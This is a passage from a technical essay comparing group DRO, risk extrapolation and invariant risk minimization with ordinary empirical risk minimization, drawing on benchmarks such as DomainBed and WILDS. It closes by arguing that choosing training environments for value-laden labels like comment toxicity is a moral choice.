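With standard training, both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every group's training examples. Under these conditions, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but it added 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless summarize the standard results as showing no improvement.

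The remedy is strong *regularization*, which restricts training so that the network cannot fit every example. Training can stop early, after one pass through the images or three through the text, or the penalty on large parameters can be increased. Sagawa and colleagues raised this penalty to 1,000 times its usual strength for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. The model then has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective affects which ones. With the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 37.8% and 86.7% on CelebA. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. Early stopping helped on all three datasets, and with early stopping group DRO's average accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points below ERM's.

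These comparisons exaggerate the benefit for images, because the same regularization made ERM much worse. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, the gains were smaller but still large: from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. For Waterbirds, they also balanced the validation data across backgrounds, which a developer with naturally collected data usually could not do.

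A model's accuracy drops more between training and testing on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, it dropped 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give small groups further help by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training risk of a group with $n_g$ examples, which is $C/10$ for a group of 100 and $C/100$ for a group of 10,000. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If $C$ is too large, the small groups do better but the large ones do worse.

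### Group DRO as reweighted training

A critic could say that group DRO is ordinary training on a different mix of data. A result that Arjovsky and colleagues used against worst-case training supports this criticism. Under technical conditions, the worst-case solution is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted sum $\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f)$ with $\lambda_e \ge 0$. At that solution, no small change to the model can lower the risk in all of the worst-off environments at once, so the gradients of those risks must cancel under some set of non-negative weights.

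For convex losses, every stationary point is a minimum, so ERM on suitably weighted data can find any solution that group DRO finds. In the three-predictor example, ERM switches from A to B once the third group has more than 60% of the weight. No weighting makes C better than B, because C has a higher risk in every group.

The equivalence is weaker for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points where the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average leaves one point with a loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou accept that such cases can exist, but argue that the usual algorithms, which alternate between adjusting weights and adjusting the model, would also miss the better solution. They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm is not substantially different from training on a well-chosen mixture.

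The mixture still has to be found, and the common choice is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency, so that all groups count equally. In the separately tuned comparison, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, fairly close to group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM, because the model fitted the rare group's training examples and did worse on the other groups. So even if group DRO only reweights the groups, it can find useful weights that group sizes alone would not give.

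### Risk extrapolation

Mixtures of the training groups cover only some of the distributions a model could face at test time. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Training on any mixture of the two, or with group DRO, therefore favours colour, even though colour is misleading in the test environment.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but possibly by more. Their first method, MM-REx, keeps the worst-case form of group DRO and lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. With $m$ environments it minimizes

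$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R_e(f)$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min}$ to 0 gives group DRO. With a negative value, the worst environment gets a weight above 1 and the others get negative weights. In Colored MNIST, $\lambda_{\min} = -7$ allows a weight of 8 on the first environment and $-7$ on the second. The colour classifier misclassifies 20% of the images in the first environment and 10% in the second, so its extrapolated risk is $8 \times 0.20 - 7 \times 0.10 = 0.90$. The best shape classifier has a risk of 0.25 in both environments, so its extrapolated risk is also 0.25. The colour classifier's extrapolated risk equals its test error because the training environments differ only in how often colour misleads, and extending that difference far enough produces the test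 environment. In other cases, negative weights can give some inputs a negative probability, and then the extrapolated risk does not correspond to any possible environment.

The second method, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

When $\beta$ is zero, this is ERM with equally weighted environments, and a very large $\beta$ makes it focus on equalizing the risks. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable than MM-REx. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 66.1% for MM-REx, 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for group DRO. They note that some of these results came from tuning on the test environment, so the figures show what the penalty can do under favourable conditions.

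V-REx can select any of the three predictors in the earlier example, depending on $\beta$. Its objective is $0.60 + 0.02\beta$ for A, about $0.80 + 0.00056\beta$ for B, and 0.96 for C. A has the lowest value for $\beta$ below about 10, B from there to about 288, and C above that, even though C's risk is higher than B's in every group. MM-REx also selects C once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below $-0.2$. With a negative weight, higher risk in the first two groups reduces the objective.

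The one good reason to choose C is to prepare for an environment more extreme than the third group. With $\lambda_{\min} = -0.2$, the extrapolated environment lies beyond the third group by 40% of the distance between that group and the average of the other two. B's risk there rises to 0.32, equal to C's, and further out C has the lower risk. If the model will serve only these three groups, C makes all of them worse off than B would, with no gain in prediction. Krueger and colleagues use equal risk as a means of generalizing, but acknowledge that some fairness researchers treat it as a goal. Whether equality could justify C on moral grounds is a separate question.

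Like group DRO, V-REx loses its effect once a network has memorized its training data, because risks that are all near zero hardly vary. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary training, if continued long enough, made both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties very small even though neither was in the loss. Applying a strong penalty too early is also harmful, because a model that has not yet learned useful features can satisfy it by giving the same answer to every input. Krueger and colleagues got their best results by increasing the penalty after about 100 passes through the data, when the model had learned useful features but had not yet begun to memorize examples.

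*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) applies REx's extrapolation to the IRMv1 penalty instead of the risk. Its method trains against the extrapolated environment where the penalty is largest, and the paper also considers penalizing variance in the penalty across environments. The aim is to get the benefit of more varied training environments from a few similar ones.

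### The shifts that REx targets

REx is meant to handle two kinds of change. One is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right prediction for each input stays the same. For example, short comments might become more common while people judge each comment as before. IRM has nothing to correct here, because the full input already predicts the label in the same way everywhere. A model with limited capacity or data may still do badly on inputs that used to be rare. REx can detect this because the model's risk is higher in environments with more of those inputs.

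The second kind is a change in the link between a feature and the label, as with colour in Colored MNIST. Krueger and colleagues tested both kinds together by also varying the mix of classes, digits or shades between the training environments. V-REx did better than IRM in all three versions. But when the mix shifted strongly, only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of 340 randomly chosen settings gave V-REx better-than-chance accuracy, and none did for IRM. A developer using V-REx would therefore have to find the few settings that work.

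Under stricter assumptions, equal risks are enough to identify causes. Krueger and colleagues consider a linear model in which the inputs include all the direct causes of $Y$, the environments intervene only on the inputs, and the noise in $Y$ is the same everywhere. Suppose some environments set an input to a fixed value $x$. If the predictor gives that input the wrong weight, its squared error is a quadratic function of $x$, so it can be the same for at most two values of $x$. Equal risks at three values therefore rule out a wrong weight. Three different interventions on each input are enough, which for 20 inputs means 60 environments.

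### Unequal label noise

The assumption about noise matters most for value-laden labels. REx is meant to remove differences in risk between environments, but one environment may have a higher risk simply because its labels are harder to predict. Krueger and colleagues warn that the method can then force predictions to be equally bad in every environment.

V-REx can even favour the wrong feature. In the example from the IRM paper, the rule based on the cause $X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20, because the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments. The rule that predicts $Y$ to be equal to its effect, $X_2$, has a risk of 1 in both. The second rule has a lower V-REx objective at every value of $\beta$, since both the sum and the variance of its risks are lower. Among linear rules without a constant term, the V-REx solution approaches this second rule as $\beta$ grows, while a large IRMv1 penalty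 leads to the rule based on $X_1$.

Krueger and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments. When the noise in the effects of $Y$ varied between environments, the squared error in REx's estimated weights stayed below 0.01. When the noise in $Y$ itself varied, the error for the non-causal variables reached 19.15 in one version, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's label variance did not solve the problem and made REx worse in the cases where it had worked.

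*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) suggests that the trouble can start when a model has barely begun to use a feature. If the environments already have different risks at that point, the V-REx penalty first encourages features that help most where the risk is highest, whether or not those features are stable. The effect disappears if the starting risks are equal.

Group DRO has a related weakness, because a group whose risk cannot fall much further may keep the highest weight indefinitely. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in speech recognizers trained on several languages. The training loss is higher for longer recordings, so Spanish, which had many of these, received a large weight even though it was among the languages the system recognized best. Group DRO raised the error rate of the worst language in 7 of 14 settings and the average error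 rate in all 14.

They made two changes. They computed each language's loss on batches of roughly equal total duration, and they replaced $\exp(\eta_q \ell_g)$ in the weight update with

$$\exp\left(\frac{\eta_q\, \ell_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)$$

A group that already has a large weight now gains less from the same loss. If predictor A's risks stayed fixed and $\alpha$ were 0.1, the best weights under the new objective would be about 0.12, 0.12 and 0.77, whereas group DRO would put all the weight on the third group. Bartelds and colleagues report a lower worst-language error than either ordinary training or group DRO in every setting, by up to 47.1% relative to ordinary training. However, the method no longer optimizes strictly for the worst group.

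A more explicit correction is to subtract a baseline $r_g$ from each group's risk and minimize the largest difference, $\max_g (R_g(f) - r_g)$. One natural baseline is the lowest risk the same kind of model can reach when trained on that group alone. Suppose the groups in the earlier table are three forums, and annotators on the third disagree so often that no model can err on fewer than 30% of its comments. With baselines of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, the largest difference is 0.10 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.22 for C, so the corrected objective picks A, as ERM did.

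The correction depends on whether 30% is unavoidable. It may reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic, but it could also come from annotators who do not understand the forum's dialect, or from too little data. In the last two cases, using the baseline would mean accepting a failure that someone could fix. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend first deciding whether the separately achievable risks are acceptable, and improving the data or the model if they are not. They regard the baselines as a statement of which outcomes people are willing to accept. Leaving the baselines out is still a decision about this, because it amounts to setting them all equal.

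### Groups that nobody specified exactly

All of this assumes that someone has already divided the data into the right groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested how much an imperfect division matters by replacing sex in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used sex directly and 37.8% for ERM. The inexact division still helped, but it included lipstick, which is closely related to sex.

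More recent work by Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, lets the groups change during training. The method groups mathematical problems by how often the language model has recently solved them, and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Across three model sizes, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by an average of 10.6% relative to standard reinforcement learning. Because problems change groups as the model improves, the method directs training towards difficult problems and guarantees nothing to a fixed group of people. It also relies on answers that can be checked, which disputed judgements about toxicity lack.

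Another option is to train without groups. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train language models on people's choices between answers while guarding against every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. They report better results than ordinary preference training when preferences shift. The developer doesn't have to name the groups whose preferences may differ, but must choose how to measure distance and how large a distance to allow. Sagawa and colleagues chose named groups partly because guarding against a broad set of distributions can make a model too cautious, by preparing it for cases that are unlikely to occur.

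## The case for ordinary empirical risk minimization

In the experiments that introduced them, IRM, group DRO and REx all beat ERM by a wide margin. But the researchers had picked datasets with a known shortcut and environments or groups that exposed it, and some of the results came from tuning on the test environment. Defenders of ERM doubt that the advantage holds outside those conditions. They think a developer who starts from a good pretrained network, trains it on varied data and tunes it carefully will do about as well as one who uses a special objective. The evidence for this is strong for average accuracy in a new environment and weaker for accuracy on the worst group.

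### DomainBed

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, produced the best-known evidence against it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They reviewed a decade of work on *domain generalization*, the problem of learning from several environments to predict in an unseen one. Researchers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better method.

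DomainBed is software that runs every method under the same conditions. The published study covers 14 algorithms and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of altered handwritten digits. The other five contain pictures grouped by source or style, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each environment in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm's *hyperparameters*, the choices a developer makes before training, such as the strength $\lambda$ of IRM's penalty. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 models in all. Except on the digits, every model started from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet.

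Someone then has to choose among the 20 settings, and the study compares three rules for doing so:

- *Training-environment validation* holds out a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. This assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones.
- *Leave-one-environment-out validation* trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training environments, and averages their accuracy on the environments they missed. This assumes that the old and new environments come from one larger population of environments.
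- *Test-environment validation* picks the settings that do best on data from the hidden environment. Researchers call this an oracle, because a developer would not have such data.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
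| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |

ERM outperformed the other three under every rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also claim that none of the 13 alternatives beat ERM by more than one point. But in their own results, CORAL, a method that matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, led ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-environment-out validation. However, they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM anywhere. They advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

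The results are closer to a tie than to a defeat for the other three methods. Under the first rule, most of the gap comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where ERM reached 40.9% and the others between 33.3% and 33.9%. On average across the other six datasets, V-REx and ERM are within 0.1 points, IRM is about 0.3 points behind, and group DRO is about 0.8 behind.

The tie is also partly built in, because IRM and V-REx with a penalty of zero are just ERM, and a search that includes very small penalties can always fall back on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most of the methods could match ERM. A score equal to ERM's may therefore mean that tuning effectively switched the penalty off, not that the penalty has no effect.

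The study also casts doubt on published gains over ERM. On PACS, one of the image datasets, a method called RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 85.5% for DomainBed's ERM. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under the same conditions as ERM, it reached 85.2%.

### Tuning on the test environment

On Colored MNIST, the model-selection rule strongly affected the results. ERM, IRM, group DRO and V-REx all scored about 52% under training-environment validation. Under test-environment validation, ERM rose to 57.8%, group DRO to 61.1%, V-REx to 67.0% and IRM to 67.7%.

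These figures average over three hidden environments, and the one where colour is reversed is decisive. Held-out data from the other two favour colour over shape, with 85% accuracy against 75%. Leaving out one of those two at a time also favours colour, because a colour rule learned in either works in the other. This method also leaves only one training environment per trial, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with.

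The reversal appears only in data from the test environment. Someone who chooses a large $\lambda$ because it scores well on those data has used the test environment to learn that colour misleads, which IRM was supposed to learn from the training environments. ERM gains less from the same information because it has no penalty weight to increase. The comparison is even less fair if ERM is tuned on training data alone.

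Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one evaluation on the test environment for each of the 20 settings, but they still reject choosing settings by test performance as a valid way to compare methods. They conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its inventors specify a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule relies on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones, which training data cannot confirm. ERM also relies on an untestable assumption, that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

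The oracle results give IRM some support, because they show that the penalty can lead a network to a better solution on Colored MNIST. But there is no way yet to find the right penalty strength without knowing the answer. The oracle results also show that small differences between algorithms are unstable. In the first version of their study, which compared nine algorithms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had IRM ahead of ERM under the oracle rule, 69.2% to 68.9%. In the published version, IRM trails ERM by 1.8 points.

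### Larger networks, pretraining and data augmentation

In DomainBed, changing the network affected accuracy more than changing the objective did. On the five picture datasets, ERM averaged 58.0% with ResNet-18 and 63.3% with the larger ResNet-50. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new environments depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet. If so, a developer gains more from a better pretrained network than from adding a penalty to the objective.

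Varied data can also help. *Data augmentation* randomly alters the training pictures, for example by cropping them, shifting their colours or turning some grey. With ResNet-50, it added only about 0.8 points on average over the same five datasets, but 4.6 points on the one made up of wildlife photographs. In their 2020 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features. A network that sees the same cow in many tints, always with the label "cow", learns not to rely on tint.

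This way of improving ERM also requires the developer to decide in advance what should not matter. Turning photographs grey is harmless if the task is to recognize animals. The equivalent for the comment moderator would be to swap the names of religions in the training comments and keep the labels, which would teach the model the developer's judgement that the religion mentioned is irrelevant to toxicity.

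Pretraining also complicates the comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that domain generalization requires an unseen test environment, but that its standard definition does not address pretrained weights. A network pretrained on a very large collection of pictures may already have been trained on cartoons or sketches, so part of ERM's success may come from testing it on environments that were not new. This does not matter to a developer who only wants a model that works, but it makes the results weaker evidence about the objectives.

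### WILDS

The DomainBed paper questioned whether its own datasets were realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label some. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which the shift arises naturally. In one, the environments are 323 wildlife cameras, and in another they are five hospitals that supplied tissue images. Others divide product reviews by customer, or satellite images by year and region.

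Koh and colleagues distinguish two goals. In domain generalization, the test environments are new, and researchers usually aim for a low average error across them. In *subpopulation shift*, the test environments all appear in the training data but in different proportions, and researchers usually aim for a low error on the environment where the model does worst. Some datasets combine the two. To illustrate the second goal, Koh and colleagues describe a model that identifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.

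On every dataset, ERM did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. This counts against the special objectives, which were meant for these conditions, but it is only weak support for ERM, which also failed to generalize well.

WILDS also overstates how often ERM performs worse under a natural shift, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell. They considered others where the shift made no appreciable difference, including restaurant and shop reviews from new users and later years, and records of police stops across races and locations, used to predict whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon. So a developer cannot assume that ordinary training will fail just because the data come from different places or populations.

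### Natural language inference

Most tests of IRM on real data had used images. Dranker, He and Belinkov (*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, 2021) tested it on natural language inference, the task of judging how two sentences are logically related, as in MultiNLI. They began with an artificial problem and made it more realistic step by step.

In the artificial version, each sentence was a single letter, and an extra letter indicated the correct label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the test reversed the meaning of the extra letter, ERM got every case wrong and IRM got every case right.

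Next, they fine-tuned the language model BERT on real sentence pairs to which they had added an artificial marker. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Last, they used a clue already present in the data. The wording of the second sentence often gives away the label by itself, and a negation such as "didn't" tends to go with contradictions. To build environments from this clue, they trained a separate model that was given only the second sentence and sorted the pairs by whether its prediction was right. They then sampled the pairs so that the clue was right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

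| Test pairs | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial marker, right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Artificial marker, right 33% of the time | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Artificial marker, always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Natural clue, points to the right label | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| No clear natural clue | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Natural clue, points to the wrong label | 62.6 | 65.1 |

IRM still helped where the clue was misleading, but its advantage shrank from 100 points to 4.3 and then to 2.5, and results varied considerably between random seeds. With the natural clue, IRM lost 6.0 points where the clue was helpful, so it would be more accurate overall only if pairs with a misleading clue were at least 2.4 times as common as pairs with a helpful one.

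ERM did reasonably well because the content of the sentences predicted the labels better than the shortcut did. Without any marker, BERT was right about 90% of the time, while the marker matched the label 80% of the time on average. In the artificial version, as in Colored MNIST, the researchers flipped some of the labels so that the genuine feature could be right only about 75% of the time, less often than the shortcut. ERM's total failure in those experiments depended on that added noise. The case for ERM is therefore weaker when people disagree about the labels. Röttger and colleagues found that people agreed little when giving their own opinion of whether a post was hateful, and a shortcut might well predict such labels better than the content does.

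Dranker and colleagues also varied the conditions one at a time. IRM tended to beat ERM when the shortcut affected many examples, when it was strongly linked to the label and when there was plenty of training data. Without these conditions, ERM usually did better, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy. They also used two test sets that other researchers had built to catch similar shortcuts. IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. The IRM model had become somewhat less sensitive to the bias that defined its environments, but not to related biases.

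### Benchmarks on which the shortcut still works

Defenders of invariance reply that many benchmarks could not reveal its benefit even if it were large. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background classifier errs on 15% of the pooled training pictures and the shape classifier on 18%. Suppose a share $p$ of the animals in a new country stand on their usual background. There, the background classifier errs on a share $1-p$ of the pictures and the shape classifier still on 18%, so the background classifier is better whenever

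$$1 - p < 0.18, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.82$$

If $p$ is 0.85, the background classifier does better in both the old countries and the new one. A benchmark that tests on the new country would correctly show that ERM does better there, but it would provide no information about a country where $p$ is 0.3 and the background classifier gets 70% of the pictures wrong.

Researchers can check for this by training many models and plotting each one's accuracy in the training environments against its accuracy in the test environment. If the two rise together, the model with the best ordinary validation score is also the best in the new environment, and ERM already optimizes the right objective. A benchmark can show a benefit from invariance only if some models gain accuracy in the training environments while losing it in the test environment.

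By this standard, DomainBed contains only one clear test of IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environment affects the relation between image and label in Colored MNIST, but probably changes only the images in the other six datasets. Those six would then be cases of covariate shift, where IRM in principle has nothing to correct. An average over all seven datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well IRM handles the problem it was designed to solve.

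Even Colored MNIST can stop exposing failures if its environments change. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding an environment where colour still usually matched the label, though less often, left the worst result far below the typical one. When colour was mostly reversed in the added environment, the worst result came much closer to the typical one, because training now included evidence against relying on colour.

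This reply weakens the inference from DomainBed to a general verdict on invariance, but it doesn't refute the case for ERM. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that did reduce performance, and existing methods still did not close the gap. The reply also brings back the problem of tuning, because invariance helps when models that perform better in the training environments perform worse in the new one, and in those conditions ordinary validation will lead the developer to choose too small a penalty.

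### Accuracy on the worst group

Average accuracy in new environments is the wrong measure for someone who wants to protect a known group. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, even when they tuned ERM separately, and DomainBed's averages do not conflict with that result. Defenders of ERM respond to such results by arguing that simpler changes to ordinary training achieve nearly the same gains.

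The simplest approach is to balance the data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) noticed that the usual datasets for studying worst-group accuracy are very unbalanced. They compared the best existing methods with two basic remedies: discarding examples until the groups or classes are equal in size, and giving more weight to the smaller ones. These remedies matched the best methods, were faster to train and added no hyperparameters. In Waterbirds, cutting all four groups to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

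Surprisingly, discarding 95% of the data can help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains why with a proof for a simple case, a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If extreme values are fairly common, a large group has more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary into the region where the small group's examples lie. Cutting the groups to equal size removes this imbalance. The proof does not extend to neural networks in general.

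*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that another remedy, retraining only the final classifier, is enough. This makes sense if ordinary training has already produced a representation that contains both the bird and the background. The problem is then how much weight the classifier gives each, and retraining it on a small set of examples in which the background does not predict the label can correct this.

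Balancing groups still requires someone to define the groups and label each training example by group. The results therefore cast doubt on the need for a worst-group objective, but not on the need to divide the data into groups. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for choosing between models and much less during training, so a developer could label a small validation set and leave the training data without group labels.

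In the broadest comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health data, training over 10,000 models. Compared with ERM, the algorithms improved accuracy on the worst group under only some types of shift. They also found that raising worst-group accuracy can make other important measures worse, so the choice of measure partly determines which method ranks best.

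Yang and colleagues found that developers without group labels can do surprisingly well by choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, where the classes might be "toxic" and "not toxic". A small example suggests why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and 20 of those are in a dialect the model handles badly. If a new version classifies 16 of the 20 correctly instead of 8, overall accuracy rises by only 0.8 points, which is easy to miss, but accuracy on the toxic class rises by 8 points. The method would not work if the neglected group were a tiny part of every class.

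An objective that targets the worst group can still beat ERM. Bartelds and colleagues' modified group DRO did so in speech recognition, though standard group DRO may need such changes to suit the data.

### Pretrained language models

Like DomainBed, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation. It applies the same remedy to models that combine several kinds of input, holding the networks, data splits, hyperparameters and selection rule fixed across nine methods and six datasets.

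A direct comparison on a language model appears to favour the special objectives. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model that is small by current standards. They trained it on reasoning problems that GPT-4.5 had rewritten in four versions with the same logical structure, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. These four subjects served as the environments. On out-of-distribution tests from four benchmarks, average accuracy was 63.8% for ERM, 66.7% for IRM and 67.3% for V-REx.

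There are two reasons to doubt that invariance produced those gains. Accuracy on familiar data also rose, by about 1.8 points for IRM and 2.3 for V-REx, although a model that gives up a useful shortcut should normally lose some accuracy there. More seriously, Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of their own method without its main component, which simply averaged the updates from the four subjects. ERM also averages, yet on the first benchmark this version reached 75.1%, compared with 65.1% for the model they call ERM, 69.1% for IRM and 69.8% for V-REx. They don't explain the ten-point gap between two apparently similar ways of averaging. Without an explanation, we can't conclude from this comparison that IRM or V-REx beats well-implemented ERM.

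The same experiments show how easily an evaluation can go wrong. When Cheng and colleagues allowed different versions of one problem to appear in both the training and the test data, measured accuracy rose by about ten points, several times the apparent benefit of IRM. Their full method, which weakens updates that conflict across the four subjects, averaged 77.0%, so comparing environments in some other form may still help language models. But the experiments used three random seeds and one small model, so even that result is weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

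For the company with the comment moderator, this evidence favours starting with a strong pretrained model and ordinary training on comments from many forums. The company should still record each comment's forum and any identity it mentions, at least for the validation data, because average accuracy would not show whether the model fails on a particular forum or identity. If it does, balancing the data is an easier first remedy than a new objective.

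## The case that choosing environments is a normative choice

If the company with the comment moderator has recorded the forum and the year of every comment, it can divide the same data into environments in more than one way. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write that environment assignments should "implicitly define variation the algorithm should become invariant or robust to." They are making a technical point, that a partition helps only if it exposes the features a model ought to ignore. The same observation is the starting point of a moral argument, which has four steps:

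1. IRM discards features whose relation to the label varies between environments, and V-REx and group DRO can give such features less weight.
2. The data do not determine the partition.
3. Different partitions of the same data can therefore produce different predictors.
4. When the label is a value judgement, "this difference between two cases should not change the verdict" is a moral claim.

If all four steps hold, anyone who chooses a partition for such labels commits themselves to a moral claim, whether they mean to or not.

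Creager and colleagues support the second step. Developers often have plenty of metadata, such as the device or hospital department that produced a medical image, but Creager and colleagues say it remains unclear how best to specify environments from it. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, reaches a similar conclusion through philosophy in *Against All Likelihood*. He argues that a statement's truth shows in its invariance, and he borrows Robert Nozick's definition of an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. But he concedes that the definition is incomplete until somebody says which transformations are admissible, and he quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who found no "golden recipe" for choosing environments in social science. The statistical conditions described earlier rule out some partitions, but they allow partitioning by either forum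 or year.

For the fourth step, Lopez-Paz cites an equivalence from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Picking out the relevant features of a problem amounts to defining the changes that leave it essentially the same, and problems that are essentially the same must have the same solution. The moral principle of treating like cases alike has the same form. It gives no guidance until someone decides which differences make two cases unlike, and when the case is a person's comment and the solution is a verdict on it, that decision is a moral judgement. Neither writer draws this conclusion, because van Fraassen was writing about physics and Lopez-Paz about factual truth.

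### Two partitions of the same comments

An invented example proves the second and third steps. Half of the comments mention a religious or racial identity ($z = 1$), and half are long ($l = 1$), independently of each other. The probability that annotators label a comment toxic is

$$P(\text{toxic}) = 0.50 + c(2z-1) + d(2l-1)$$

$c$ measures how strongly an identity mention predicts the label, and is 0.20 in forum 1 and 0.10 in forum 2. $d$ measures how strongly length predicts the label, and is 0.20 in year 1 and 0.10 in year 2. Each combination of forum and year supplies a quarter of the comments. The model's only inputs are $z$ and $l$. The table gives the share of each kind of comment that annotators call toxic.

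| Kind of comment | Forum 1 | Forum 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a mention | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Short, with a mention | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Long, without a mention | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Short, without a mention | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Suppose the company splits the comments by forum. Among comments with a mention, the toxic rate is 0.70 in forum 1 and 0.60 in forum 2. Among long comments, the rate is 0.65 in both forums, because each forum has equal numbers of comments from the two years.

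A representation here is just a choice of which of the four kinds of comment to treat alike, and there are 15 possible choices. From forum 1 to forum 2, the toxic rate falls by 0.10 for both kinds with a mention and rises by 0.10 for both kinds without one. A set of kinds therefore has a stable rate only if half of its kinds have a mention. Only three of the 15 representations meet this condition for every set. One treats every comment alike. Another groups long comments that have a mention with short ones that don't, and groups the other two kinds together. Both of these predict 0.50 for every comment, so they are useless. The third groups comments by length and predicts 0.65 for long ones and 0.35 for short ones. IRM selects the third, so it keeps length and drops identity.

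If the company splits by year instead, the toxic rate for comments that mention an identity is 0.65 in both years, while the rate for long comments is 0.70 in the first year and 0.60 in the second. IRM now keeps identity mentions as a feature and drops length.

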